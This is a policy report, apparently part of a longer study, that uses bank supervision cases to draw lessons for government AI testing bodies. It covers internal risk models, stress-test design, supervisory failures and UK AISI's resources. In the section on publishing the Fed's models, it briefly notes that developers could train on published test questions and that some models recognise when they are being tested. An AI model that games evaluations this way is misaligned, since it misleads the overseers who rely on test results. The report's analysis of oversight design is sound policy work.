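The lower estimates were also wrong. If capital requirements for loans under the new system had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. The banks charged higher interest on these loans than on the others, which suggests that they knew about the risk. They also understated it most when they had most to gain, for example when they were short of capital. The problem was worse under an advanced version of the system, which let banks estimate more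 of the numbers themselves.

When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate for that borrower didn't change significantly, which suggests that bankers didn't go through their files and lower the figures. But by 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues think that the reform changed banks' incentives and so made their models worse. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) also applies this law to regulation.

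Behn and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible, but the banks had too little capital whatever the reason. Supervisors had examined and approved each of these models before banks used it to calculate their capital requirements.

American evidence supports the same conclusion. Large companies often borrow from several banks through one shared loan, called a syndicated loan, and US regulators collect each bank's risk estimate for it. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan, using data on 15 very large banks and nearly 15,000 loans from 2010 to 2013. It found that banks with less capital reported less risk. Low-capital banks' estimates of the probability of default were up to one percentage point lower than those of high-capital banks. For a typical loan, a difference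 that large could change risk-weighted assets (the bank's assets adjusted for risk, which determine its required capital) by a third.

A regulatory motive is a more likely reason for low-capital banks' lower risk estimates than bolder banks honestly thinking their borrowers are safer. Plosser and Santos found that the link with capital remained after they allowed for each bank's lasting characteristics, including its attitude to risk. Low-capital banks' estimates also did a poorer job of explaining the interest rates those banks charged, which is odd if the banks believed the estimates. The pattern was concentrated among private companies, where outsiders have less information with which to challenge a bank.

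However, Plosser and Santos compared banks only with each other. If every bank in a syndicate had understated the risk by the same amount, none would have looked biased. The median could also be an unreliable benchmark, because on average fewer than three banks reported an estimate for each loan. The German study is stronger here because it used actual defaults.

The German study found that banks were most optimistic about the safest companies, while the American study found that they were most optimistic about riskier ones. Both teams explain their result by the shape of the Basel formula. A small change to a low probability of default saves a lot of capital, so German banks had most to gain from safe borrowers, while American banks needed a bigger change to get the same saving on risky ones. An explanation that fits opposite results is weak evidence of motive. Both studies also found that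 banks short of capital reported less risk, which is much better evidence.

### The ECB's review and the European benchmarks

The largest check on internal models took five years. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which the ECB and national supervisors began in 2016. They wanted the models' results to differ, in the words of an ECB announcement, "only when the underlying risks are different."

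The investigators reported more than 5,800 problems and rated about 30% of them as severe. Loans to large companies and other borrowers that rarely default were particularly difficult to model. For these loans, 96% of investigations found at least one severe problem with the estimates of default or loss. Banks had seen so few defaults that they had to rely on outside data, which didn't always reflect their own borrowers.

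The ECB still concluded that banks could go on using internal models. Some of the problems arose because national authorities had interpreted the rules differently, so the total overstates how bad the modelling was. But the ECB also issued or prepared 253 formal decisions in response to its findings, and about three quarters of them limited how a bank could use a model, for instance by changing one of its estimates or ruling out certain loans. Together with model changes that the ECB approved, these limits were expected to raise the risk-weighted assets involved by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the basic requirement of 8%, that means €22 billion of extra capital.

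The ECB used the limits to correct estimates that were too low, and it had no similar reason to intervene when a cautious bank had set its estimates too high. The 12% therefore reflects the size of the errors in banks' favour more than the balance of all errors.

Rebuilding a model takes time, and the ECB gave banks more than a year to fix most of the problems. The limits usually stayed in force until the ECB confirmed the repair in writing, so banks had to hold the extra capital in the meantime and had a good reason to hurry. The ECB could order a bank to change its method where the rules prescribed one, but more often asked for better documentation, analysis or justification where the rules left the design to the bank. Investigators of AI models will also find it hard to order specific changes while there are few agreed standards for a good safety test.

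An on-site investigation examines one bank's model in depth, but it is a slow way to compare 65 banks. To compare them, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, runs a regular benchmarking exercise. Banks apply their models to the same portfolios and report the results, and supervisors follow up on the results that stand out. If four banks estimate that a company has a 0.6% chance of default and a fifth estimates 0.2%, supervisors would ask the fifth to explain the difference. Plosser and Santos mention a similar British exercise from 2012, in which banks gave different default and loss estimates for the same hypothetical portfolio.

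Benchmarking takes few resources and helps supervisors decide where to send their investigators. But it can't detect a mistake that all the banks share, and it may encourage one. Plosser and Santos warn that banks that know about the comparison may report what they expect the others to report instead of what they believe, which would make the results more alike but no more accurate.

International regulators eventually came to trust the models less. The final version of Basel III, the successor to Basel II, no longer lets banks estimate their own loss given default for some types of borrower that rarely default. It also sets a floor, so a bank using internal models can't have total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

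### Two designs for a stress test

Supervisors can run a stress test without using the bank's models. The Federal Reserve invents a severe recession, collects detailed data from the banks and estimates their losses with its own models. Large American banks also run their own stress tests, but the Fed's results determine how much capital they need. Roughly speaking, if the Fed projects that a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12% to 9%, the bank has to hold a stress capital buffer of 3%, plus an allowance for dividends, on top of its minimum requirement.

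In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), Michael Barr, a Fed governor who was at the Treasury in 2009, recalls that the stress test began as an emergency measure to stop a loss of confidence in the banks. The first test covered the 19 largest banks. Markets believed the results partly because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that fell short and couldn't raise money privately. The test now applies to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026).

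In the EU-wide test, which the EBA coordinates, banks estimate their losses with their own models. To limit their optimism, the EBA gives them a common scenario and a long list of constraints. For example, they must assume that their balance sheets stay the same size, so no bank can claim that it would have avoided losses by selling its worst assets. Supervisors then compare each bank's results with those of other banks and with their own estimates, and send back figures that look too optimistic.

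The European design uses what banks know about their own business, and a bank may learn from doing the work. But supervisors have to argue with dozens of banks that all want a mild result, and a bank with good modellers may persuade them even when it is wrong. The American design removes this conflict of interest and treats every bank alike. But one mistake in the Fed's models affects every bank at once, and a standard model may be inaccurate for a bank with an unusual business.

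A government body that writes and runs its own AI evaluations is using something like the American design. Under something like the European design, the developer would run tests to a government's specification and then defend the results, as European banks do.

### How OFHEO's published test failed

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators had tied capital requirements to a stress test only once. The test covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that together owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) in 1992 to supervise them, and the agency took almost ten years to develop the test. When the test came into force in 2002, experts called it state of the art. Three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that companies meeting this standard had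 almost no risk of insolvency.

Both companies comfortably passed the test in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and the rescue eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the most important part of OFHEO's stress test, the part covering 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. OFHEO had estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997, and it never updated the estimates or added new variables while the rule was in force. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted.

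The researchers then worked out what OFHEO would have seen if it had kept the model up to date. They re-estimated it every quarter, first with the original variables and then with additional ones, such as borrowers' credit scores. The law required the companies to hold capital of at least 0.45% of the value of the loans they guaranteed, so a projected loss above that level should have been a warning.

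| Version of the model | Projected loss passes 0.45% | Projected loss at the time of the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO published it | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | About 3.7% |

OFHEO's own model first signaled trouble in the quarter when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed. An updated version would have signaled it the year before.

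The imagined recession was also too mild. OFHEO took its house prices from the slump in Texas and neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993. In that scenario, prices fell by 11% from their peak, compared with 18% in the real crisis. Frame and colleagues criticise OFHEO for letting prices rise slightly during the scenario's first ten quarters, when new mortgages are most likely to default, but not for failing to foresee a fall that surprised almost everyone. With the real path of house prices and the best version of the model, the test would have shown a shortage of capital about two years before the takeover.

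Even this improved test, if run in 2005, would have missed more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008. Those mortgages dated from 2006 and 2007, and the test counted only loans already on the companies' books. Congress's audit office had advised OFHEO in 2002 against trying to predict future business, because doing so would be speculative.

OFHEO left its model alone for so long partly because any important change would have meant a lot of administrative work. The law required it to describe the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it, and to invite public comment on the rule. OFHEO printed every equation and estimate in the government's official journal. Its acting director said the model couldn't be "a black box", because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed to predict their capital requirements. The two companies were also among the most powerful lobbyists in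 Washington, spending $172.4 million between 1998 and 2007.

Frame and colleagues think full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise. It gave the companies less reason to invest in their own risk management and would have let them take risks the model didn't capture. But the paper doesn't show that the companies deliberately did so. The case is better evidence that publishing a test can keep it from being updated than that it leads firms to cheat, and the lack of updates also had other causes, including the lobbying.

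It also casts doubt on whether outsiders will find the mistakes in a published model. Anyone could read OFHEO's equations, and some very good economists praised the test. But the companies didn't publish data on their individual loans at the time, so outsiders couldn't easily check the model against what borrowers were doing.

### The dispute over publishing the Fed's models

Banks complained for years that they couldn't see how the Fed reached its stress test results. In December 2024 the Fed promised to publish its models and invite comment, and industry groups sued it the same month for more transparency. ABA Banking Journal (2025), a magazine published by one of those groups, quotes the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, who largely agreed with the banks. She criticised the test's limited transparency, its "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of a meaningful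 way to appeal. The volatility makes it hard for a bank to plan, because its capital requirement can jump from one year to the next for reasons it can't predict.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) summarises two proposals the Fed made in October 2025. One was to publish the models and ask for comments every year on the scenarios and any important changes to the models. The other asked for comments on the 2026 scenarios. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Waller (2025) made a legal argument for disclosure. He said the Fed has to explain how it calculates the results because they help to set capital requirements. Miran (2025), another governor, expected outside scrutiny to improve the models, which had never faced rigorous public testing.

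Barr was the only governor to vote against. In his October 2025 statement, he warned that publication would make the test "weaker and less credible", partly because banks would game it. Suppose the Fed's model predicts the same losses on all commercial property loans. A bank that knows this can move from loans on well-occupied warehouses, which pay low interest, to loans on half-empty offices, which pay more. This raises its real risk without changing its test result. If many banks exploit the same gap in the model, they all become exposed to the same danger.

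Barr also worried that the test would become "ossified", as OFHEO's had. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep banks' stress capital buffers unchanged until 2027, so that it could correct the models in response to comments before using them. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saying that this was the stagnation he had predicted. The Fed still ran the test that summer, but the results had no effect on the buffers. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since a reform in 2020. New buffers might therefore have been lower for many banks, so although the freeze left the requirements out of date, it did not necessarily make them lenient.

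*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the changes on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one. Barr again cast the only vote against. The final rules are close to the proposals, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed will invite comments every year and, from 2028, average each bank's two most recent results. It expects this to reduce the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level.

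The averaging directly addresses the banks' complaint about volatility and doesn't require the Fed to publish anything. Nobody will know for some years whether publishing the models leads banks to game them. The clearest sign would be banks moving into assets whose risks the published models understate, but those assets may look safe until the next recession.

Another option is to stop using the test to set capital. Banking Dive reports that Barr has suggested this because the Fed could then keep changing the test and use it to look for weaknesses at particular banks. He admits that capital requirements would fit each bank less closely, and proposes individual requirements to compensate. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, objects that the Fed would be abandoning its move towards transparency. Like Barr, Christopher Appel of the campaign group Better Markets, a former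 Fed official, wants the Fed to use the test flexibly to find weaknesses. He also wants it to challenge banks' assumptions.

A bank's claim to see a test in advance depends largely on what happens if it does badly. The claim is weak if a poor result only leads to more questions from supervisors, but much stronger if it raises the bank's legal requirements, and in the United States the banks went to court over it. AI testing bodies can mostly keep their tests secret for now, since a bad result rarely has legal consequences for the developer. If governments start to block releases because of test results, they should expect developers to demand advance access too. Publishing the tests would probably do more damage in AI than in banking, because a developer can train a model directly on published questions, and some models can already recognise when they are being tested.

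### Looking good on the day

Even a secret test has a weakness if firms know when it will take place. A bank's balance sheet changes every day, but many rules measure it only on particular dates. One example is the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, whatever their risk. Some foreign banks active in American short-term lending markets have had to report this ratio only for the last day of the quarter. They tend to cut back their lending and borrowing just before that day and return to normal soon afterwards, which makes them look smaller and safer than they were for most of the quarter. The reported figures are true for that day, so this isn't fraud.

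Regulators can make this less worthwhile by measuring an average over the whole quarter, as American rules do for much of the leverage ratio. The Fed can't easily do that in a stress test, because it needs detailed data on every loan and security at one moment. But it can wait until after the measurement date to show banks the scenario. If banks see it earlier, they can sell the assets that it hits hardest and buy them back later.

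The Fed's 2025 proposal moved the measurement date from December 31 to September 30 to allow time for public comments on the scenarios, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The Fed published its draft scenarios for 2026 in late October 2025. If it keeps to that timetable, banks will first see the scenario after the date on which their balance sheets are measured. They could still guess at it in September, because the Fed also publishes guides to how it designs scenarios.

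Under the final rules, the Fed will also test banks with large trading businesses against two different market shocks each year and count whichever causes the larger loss. These banks can change their positions within hours, so one could arrange its trades to do well in one kind of crash, but it may then do badly in the other.

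## Official inquiries into supervisory failures

When a supervisor misses a disaster, the government usually asks someone to find out why. The investigators can read confidential files and question the officials involved, so they often see what outside researchers can't. Information protects people only if it reaches the authority, someone reads and understands it, the right people hear about it, and they act. Inquiries are good at showing which of these steps went wrong.

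### Madoff: complaints that nobody checked against the trades

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known stockbroking firm in New York and an investment business that was a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with later investors' money. After he confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated how the agency had missed the fraud. He set out his findings in the SEC OIG's 477-page *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009) quotes him as saying that the SEC had received "more than ample information in the form of detailed and substantive complaints."

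Kotz counted six such complaints between 1992 and 2008. The best known came from Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist who listed about 30 warning signs in 2005. The SEC examined Madoff three times and investigated him twice, but its staff never properly checked whether he was trading at all. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reprints parts of Kotz's summary.

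That check would have been easy, because Madoff claimed to trade huge amounts of shares and options, and real trades leave records with other firms. In the 2004 examination, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory organisation for trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. The next year, examiners asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff said he had made through it. The institution replied that it had no record of such activity, and the examiners didn't follow up. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the central depository for US shares. He expected them to catch him within days, but they never used the number to check his holdings.

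Inexperience explains part of this failure. The 2004 team consisted of lawyers who knew little about options trading. Two SEC offices also examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. Kotz found no evidence that anyone on these teams had an improper connection with Madoff, so the revolving door is not a good explanation. More data wouldn't have helped much, because the SEC already had reason to be suspicious. It lacked someone who knew which outside record would settle the question and insisted on getting it.

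### Wirecard: skilled staff and divided powers

Wirecard was a payments company in the DAX 30, Germany's main share index. In June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, and it filed for insolvency within days. At the European Commission's request, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) examined how German officials had supervised the company's accounts. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) covers the period from 2015.

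Unlike Kotz, ESMA found the staff highly skilled and their numbers adequate. But Germany had split the work between two bodies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) examined companies' accounts first. BaFin, the state's financial supervisor, could request an examination, but could take one over only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. BaFin didn't ask for enough detail about the Wirecard examinations, and FREP didn't provide it, so BaFin lacked the information to form such doubts.

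The law required both bodies to tell the public prosecutor if they suspected a crime such as fraud, but both thought they needed strong evidence first, and ESMA concluded that they might not have the powers to obtain it. BaFin notified the prosecutor on June 18, 2020, after Wirecard's auditor reported that someone had falsified confirmations of the €1.9 billion. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

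FREP was examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, which it had picked through routine sampling, when allegations from the press and whistle-blowers appeared. ESMA thought FREP should have looked into them more thoroughly and with more scepticism. FREP then failed to select the company for examination from 2016 to 2018, and BaFin didn't ask it to. In early 2019 the press made serious allegations about Wirecard's business through partner firms and questioned whether some of the revenue existed. The authorities waited until October to add that business to an examination already under way.

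Some warnings reached BaFin but not the people there who needed them. The team responsible for company accounts missed relevant articles, including some that had made Wirecard's share price fall sharply. Another team received a complaint that should have raised doubts about the accounts, but it decided the complaint mattered only to other teams and didn't pass it on. ESMA recommended, among other things, that both authorities read the international financial press.

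ESMA was also worried about BaFin's independence. Some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded securities related to Wirecard, and BaFin didn't have full information about what its employees owned. BaFin also reported to the finance ministry in such detail, sometimes before it acted, that the ministry could have interfered, although ESMA saw no concrete evidence that it had. The review concentrated on company accounts, so it didn't cover BaFin's most criticised decision, the two-month ban in 2019 on betting against Wirecard's shares.

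Germany has since abolished the two-tier system and made BaFin responsible for all supervision of company accounts, according to an ESMA follow-up published by IEU Monitoring (2024). This removes the gap between the two bodies, but a complaint can still get stuck between two teams within one agency.

### Silicon Valley Bank: problems that supervisors had seen

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion by the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so the customers who held them had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion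 and needed new capital. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day and were waiting to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on March 10.

When it announced the results of its own review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about those they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, three times the average for its peers. The Fed had issued 54 since 2019. The Federal Reserve published a list of the open ones, which fall into these groups:

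| Subject | Findings still open | When supervisors raised them |
|---|---|---|
| IT, data security and suppliers | 15 | June 2019 to January 2023 |
| Liquidity (having enough cash to meet withdrawals) | 6 | November 2021 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 | May 2022 |
| Lending and capital planning | 3 | August 2021 and August 2022 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | June 2022 |
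| Interest-rate models | 1 | November 2022 |
| Trust services | 1 | November 2022 |

The total of 31 findings overstates how well informed the supervisors were. Nearly half of the findings were about IT and suppliers, which had little to do with the collapse. Only one was directly about interest rates, and supervisors raised it less than four months before the bank failed. The six liquidity findings were much more relevant, and the bank had 16 months to deal with them.

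Those findings should have led to a worse rating. In autumn 2021 the new supervisory team considered downgrading the bank's governance rating. It waited because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and officials wanted more evidence before reversing that judgement. Supervisors downgraded the rating in August 2022. They then planned a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems. The memorandum was still in draft when the bank failed.

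Many staff told the Fed's reviewers that expectations had changed after 2018. They felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before criticising them, though no written policy required this. In 2021 they dropped a planned memorandum about SVB's IT because they didn't expect policymakers to support it. Staffing was also a problem. Banks' assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022, while the number of Fed supervisors fell by 3%. SVB's new supervisory team wasn't complete until August 2022, more than a year after the bank moved into the category for large banks.

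The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes a Fed planning tool called BETR that recommended how many hours examiners should spend on each type of risk. For SVB in 2019, it recommended 50 hours on liquidity and 3,920 on credit. Officials said that the Fed had developed the tool for banks with less than $10 billion in assets and had never tested it on banks of SVB's size. Supervisors disagreed about how far they were allowed to depart from the recommended hours, which one called "a detrimental handcuff," but they did spend more hours on the bank than BETR recommended.

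In June 2022, nine months before SVB failed, the Fed's surveillance team named the bank's parent company as one of the institutions with the highest unrealised losses on bonds. It warned that such institutions might have to sell at a loss if depositors left, and it put the company on a watch list. The supervisors responsible for the bank didn't change their focus. In August they wrote that its large holdings of cash and bonds partly offset the risks of its rapid growth. Brazil's central bank passes its alerts on formally, but the inspector general's account doesn't suggest that SVB's supervisors had to respond to the surveillance team.

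The Fed also blamed looser rules adopted after a 2018 law, which delayed stricter supervision of the bank by at least three years. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes this and points instead to inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate increases. Higher rates did cause the losses on the bonds, but every bank faced the same rates, and supervisors are supposed to identify the banks that can't cope with them.

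### The Consolidated Audit Trail: a database that took a decade

The Consolidated Audit Trail project was badly run, and its history comes from rules, official orders and court rulings rather than from a single inquiry. After the flash crash of 2010, the SEC wanted a record of every order to buy or sell US shares and options, from when a customer places it until it is filled or cancelled. Unlike MIDAS, the audit trail would also identify the customer.

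In July 2012 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, to build the database together. A committee of competitors was now responsible for the project. Its members had to pay for a system that would help the SEC watch their markets, had little commercial use for it, and needed the SEC's approval to change their plan. The SEC didn't approve the plan until November 2016.

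In January 2017 the exchanges gave the contract to Thesys, an affiliate of the trading firm that had supplied MIDAS. The exchanges were supposed to start sending data that November but began about a year late. In early 2019 they dropped Thesys and chose FINRA, one of the losing bidders. Brokers started reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash, and the customer records took until 2024.

By 2025 the system cost roughly $250 million a year to run, far more than the SEC had expected in 2016. Brokers and exchanges fought over how to split the cost. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers, and the trading firm Citadel Securities and a brokers' association sued. A federal appeals court set the plan aside in July 2025, partly because the SEC had relied on an outdated analysis of the costs. The ruling left the system in place but reopened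 the question of who should pay for it.

Privacy was the other main objection. The original design included Social Security numbers and dates of birth, which would have made the database very attractive to hackers. The SEC removed the Social Security numbers in 2020. In February 2025 it also stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most American individuals, leaving a code for each customer. A civil liberties group had sued in 2024, arguing that collecting everyone's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing is an unconstitutional search. The breach at the Comptroller's office suggests the worry about hackers, at least, was reasonable.

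The SEC could probably have avoided some of the delay by building the database itself, though it would have needed money from Congress. It could also have set the privacy limits before anyone designed the system. Ordering the regulated firms to build it saved public money but gave control of the timetable to organisations that had little reason to hurry.

### Where the chain broke

Most of these failures had several causes, but each cause has a clearest example.

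| Cause | Clearest example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Data missing | Flash crash | The SEC had no single record of who had placed which orders |
| Data unread | Wirecard | BaFin's accounts team missed press reports that moved the share price |
| Skill lacking | Madoff | Examiners didn't know how to check options trades, or why an odd reply mattered |
| Warning not passed on | Wirecard | One BaFin team kept a complaint that the accounts team needed |
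| Authority not used | Silicon Valley Bank | Supervisors delayed a downgrade and never finished the memorandum |
| Project badly governed | Consolidated Audit Trail | Competing exchanges ran a project they didn't want to pay for |

Some cases are hard to classify. Wirecard's supervisors didn't use all the authority they had, but they may also have had too little. SVB's regional examiners lacked experience with large banks, so they may have been slow to act partly because they didn't see how serious the problems were. The same causes explain some failures outside these inquiries. OFHEO didn't update its stress test as the mortgage market changed, and many supervisory pilots stall because nobody is responsible for them after the prototype stage.

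In the Madoff, Wirecard and SVB cases, officials had a good warning well before the collapse, so software that only produced more warnings would have done little. Giving each warning to a named official, with a deadline for a written answer, would have been more useful. An AI testing body that finds a dangerous ability in a model needs a similar procedure. Otherwise, officials could fail to act on the finding in time, as happened with the surveillance team's report on SVB.

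### Tarullo's case that supervision will keep failing

In his 2026 article, Tarullo argues that failures like SVB's will recur even when agency leaders want strict supervision. In his view, capital rules reflect a decision about how much risk society will accept in exchange for more lending, and supervisors should stop banks from undermining that decision while obeying the rules. SVB met the capital rules because they didn't require a bank of its size to count losses on bonds it hadn't sold. It reported about $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but at market prices its liabilities exceeded its assets by about $3 billion.

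Tarullo thinks supervisors' incentives often keep them from doing this job. Leaders who take risk seriously keep adding priorities to the checklist, and a supervisor who neglects it to investigate an unusual bond portfolio may be reprimanded. Over the years, Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether the fear of a critical report after a bank failure changes this. They mostly told him that a failure is unlikely and far off, while ignoring their bosses' priorities hurts their careers immediately.

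Political pressure also favours leniency. A bank that thinks its supervisor is too strict will complain to agency leaders or to Congress, but in good times hardly anyone lobbies for stricter supervision. In 2006, members of Congress from both parties attacked proposed guidance that would have discouraged risky lending on commercial property. More than 500 banks failed over the next few years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans.

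The banking agencies' current leaders instead want supervisors to concentrate on "material financial risks" and spend less time on banks' procedures and paperwork. SVB gives them some support, since its supervisors raised 15 findings about IT and suppliers and only one about interest rates. The Fed's inspector general also found that supervisors of large banks tended to focus on risk management and processes. Tarullo accepts that supervisors can be too fussy about procedures, but calls this policy "badly misguided." Weak procedures often come before losses, and by the time a risk shows up in the accounts, it may be too late to fix.

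Another reply is that supervision works most of the time. The studies of Little Rock's thrifts and of top-ranked bank companies suggest that closer supervision reduces risk, and Tarullo agrees that it usually does. But he worries about rare, expensive failures, which an average effect can hide. Three of America's 30 or so largest banks failed within two months in 2023. That is hard to dismiss as bad luck, although he thinks the third might have survived if the first two had.

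Tarullo considers several reforms. Replacing supervision with much higher capital requirements would reduce lending or push it to less regulated firms. Paying supervisors bonuses linked to the market price of a bank's shares and debt would reward them for information that investors don't have. The Fed's system for the eight American banks that matter most to the global financial system brings in economists and market specialists and lets supervisors raise half-formed concerns informally. Extending it to thousands of banks would take far more experts than the agencies have.

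He therefore puts most hope in AI, though he admits this sounds a bit like a *deus ex machina*. An agency would give its own model everything the agency knows about each bank, including confidential documents and letters. The model would flag possible weaknesses, supervisors would have to investigate each one, and the agency would record what they concluded and who approved or overruled them. The model could raise unpopular concerns without the career risk a junior supervisor would face.

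This might have helped in the Madoff case, where a good system could have linked complaints that different offices held. The proposal is less convincing for SVB, because the surveillance team had already flagged the right risk and the supervisors didn't act on it. The most useful part of the proposal is probably the written record of who dismissed a warning and why. As Tarullo notes, agencies could start keeping one without AI.

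### What inquiries miss

Inquiries study failures, so they can't show how often the same behaviour does no harm. Kotz's report doesn't say how many equally detailed complaints to the SEC turned out to be wrong. SVB had 31 open findings, three times as many as its peers, but that doesn't show how many banks with 31 findings survive. In June 2022 the surveillance team also named other banks with large bond losses, and most banks with such losses didn't fail. If supervisors had treated every such warning as an emergency, they would have spent much of their time on banks that turned out to be fine.

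Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a reasonable decision look careless. ESMA's reviewers tried to ignore what they had since learned about Wirecard and challenged each other when they thought hindsight was affecting their judgment. This is sensible, but nobody can fully forget that the money was missing. In autumn 2021 it may have seemed fair to give SVB more time, since interest rates were near zero and other supervisors had recently called the bank satisfactory. The inaction after June 2022 is much harder to defend, because by then rates were rising quickly and the Fed's own staff had identified the danger.

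The choice of investigator matters too. The Fed reviewed itself in under seven weeks. Michael Barr, who led the review, had been in charge of the Fed's supervision since July 2022, and the review put much of the blame on changes made under his predecessor. The inspector general, who took longer and didn't report to Barr, also found that the Fed had acted too late, which makes that conclusion more believable. The Fed's routine checks on its supervisors hadn't helped. In 2022 its staff in Washington gave the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks the top rating, "Strong", and praised the team responsible for SVB.

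American law requires an inspector general's review when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. Most of the resulting reports are about small banks, because the government has usually rescued large ones. No law requires a report when a supervisor persuades a bank to sell its riskiest bonds in time, and the supervisor may never know whether the bank would otherwise have failed.

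## The people, money and tools of government AI testing bodies

Government AI testing bodies are too new to have been through many inquiries of this kind, so the best evidence on their capacity comes from budgets, job advertisements, published tools and results, and press reports. By late 2026 the British institute was well funded and busy, while its American counterpart had about an eighth of the money and no permanent head.

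### UK AISI's budget, staff and pay

The British government's 2025 spending plans gave UK AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This is part of a £2 billion AI allocation that runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine, so the institute would get about £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If ministers spread that over the last three years, the institute would have about £100 million a year in those years.

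The AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, and its parent department, DSIT (2026), now counts more than 100. According to its early progress reports, the institute recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Adam Beaumont, its interim director for a time, had been Chief AI Officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the UK government's *Interim Director*.

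People who come from AI companies know how developers build and test their models, which is the kind of knowledge the SEC wanted from its Wall Street postings. They may also still have friends at their old employers or own shares in them. BaFin didn't have full information about its staff's investments, but an AI testing body with a few hundred employees at most should be able to get more complete information.

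The AI Security Institute pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Its advertisements for technical jobs in 2025 offered between £65,000 and £145,000, much of it as an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. Its advertisement for a senior non-technical post, *Head of Business Operations*, offers £67,250 to £79,440. Leading developers can pay a good researcher several times these amounts, including shares.

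The institute could afford to narrow the gap by paying its technical staff much more. If 100 of them earned £110,000 on average, their pay would come to £11 million a year, less than a fifth of its budget. But the institute belongs to a government department and has to justify its salaries against those of other civil servants. American bank regulators had a similar problem until 1989, when Congress let them set their own pay.

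The rest of the budget has to cover other staff, contractors, grants and computing. The institute can also use the national AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 specialised chips. The institute probably needs those chips mostly for research on open-weight models, which it can run itself.

A testing body's computing budget also affects its results. Evaluators usually limit how much computing an AI agent can use on a task. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that raising this limit changed how capable a model appeared, which tasks it could solve and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. A testing body that can't afford long runs may therefore conclude that a model is less dangerous than it is.

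### Hiring without open competition

British civil service jobs normally require a fair and open competition, which can take months. In 2024 UK AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, that the people it wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what the two worked out.

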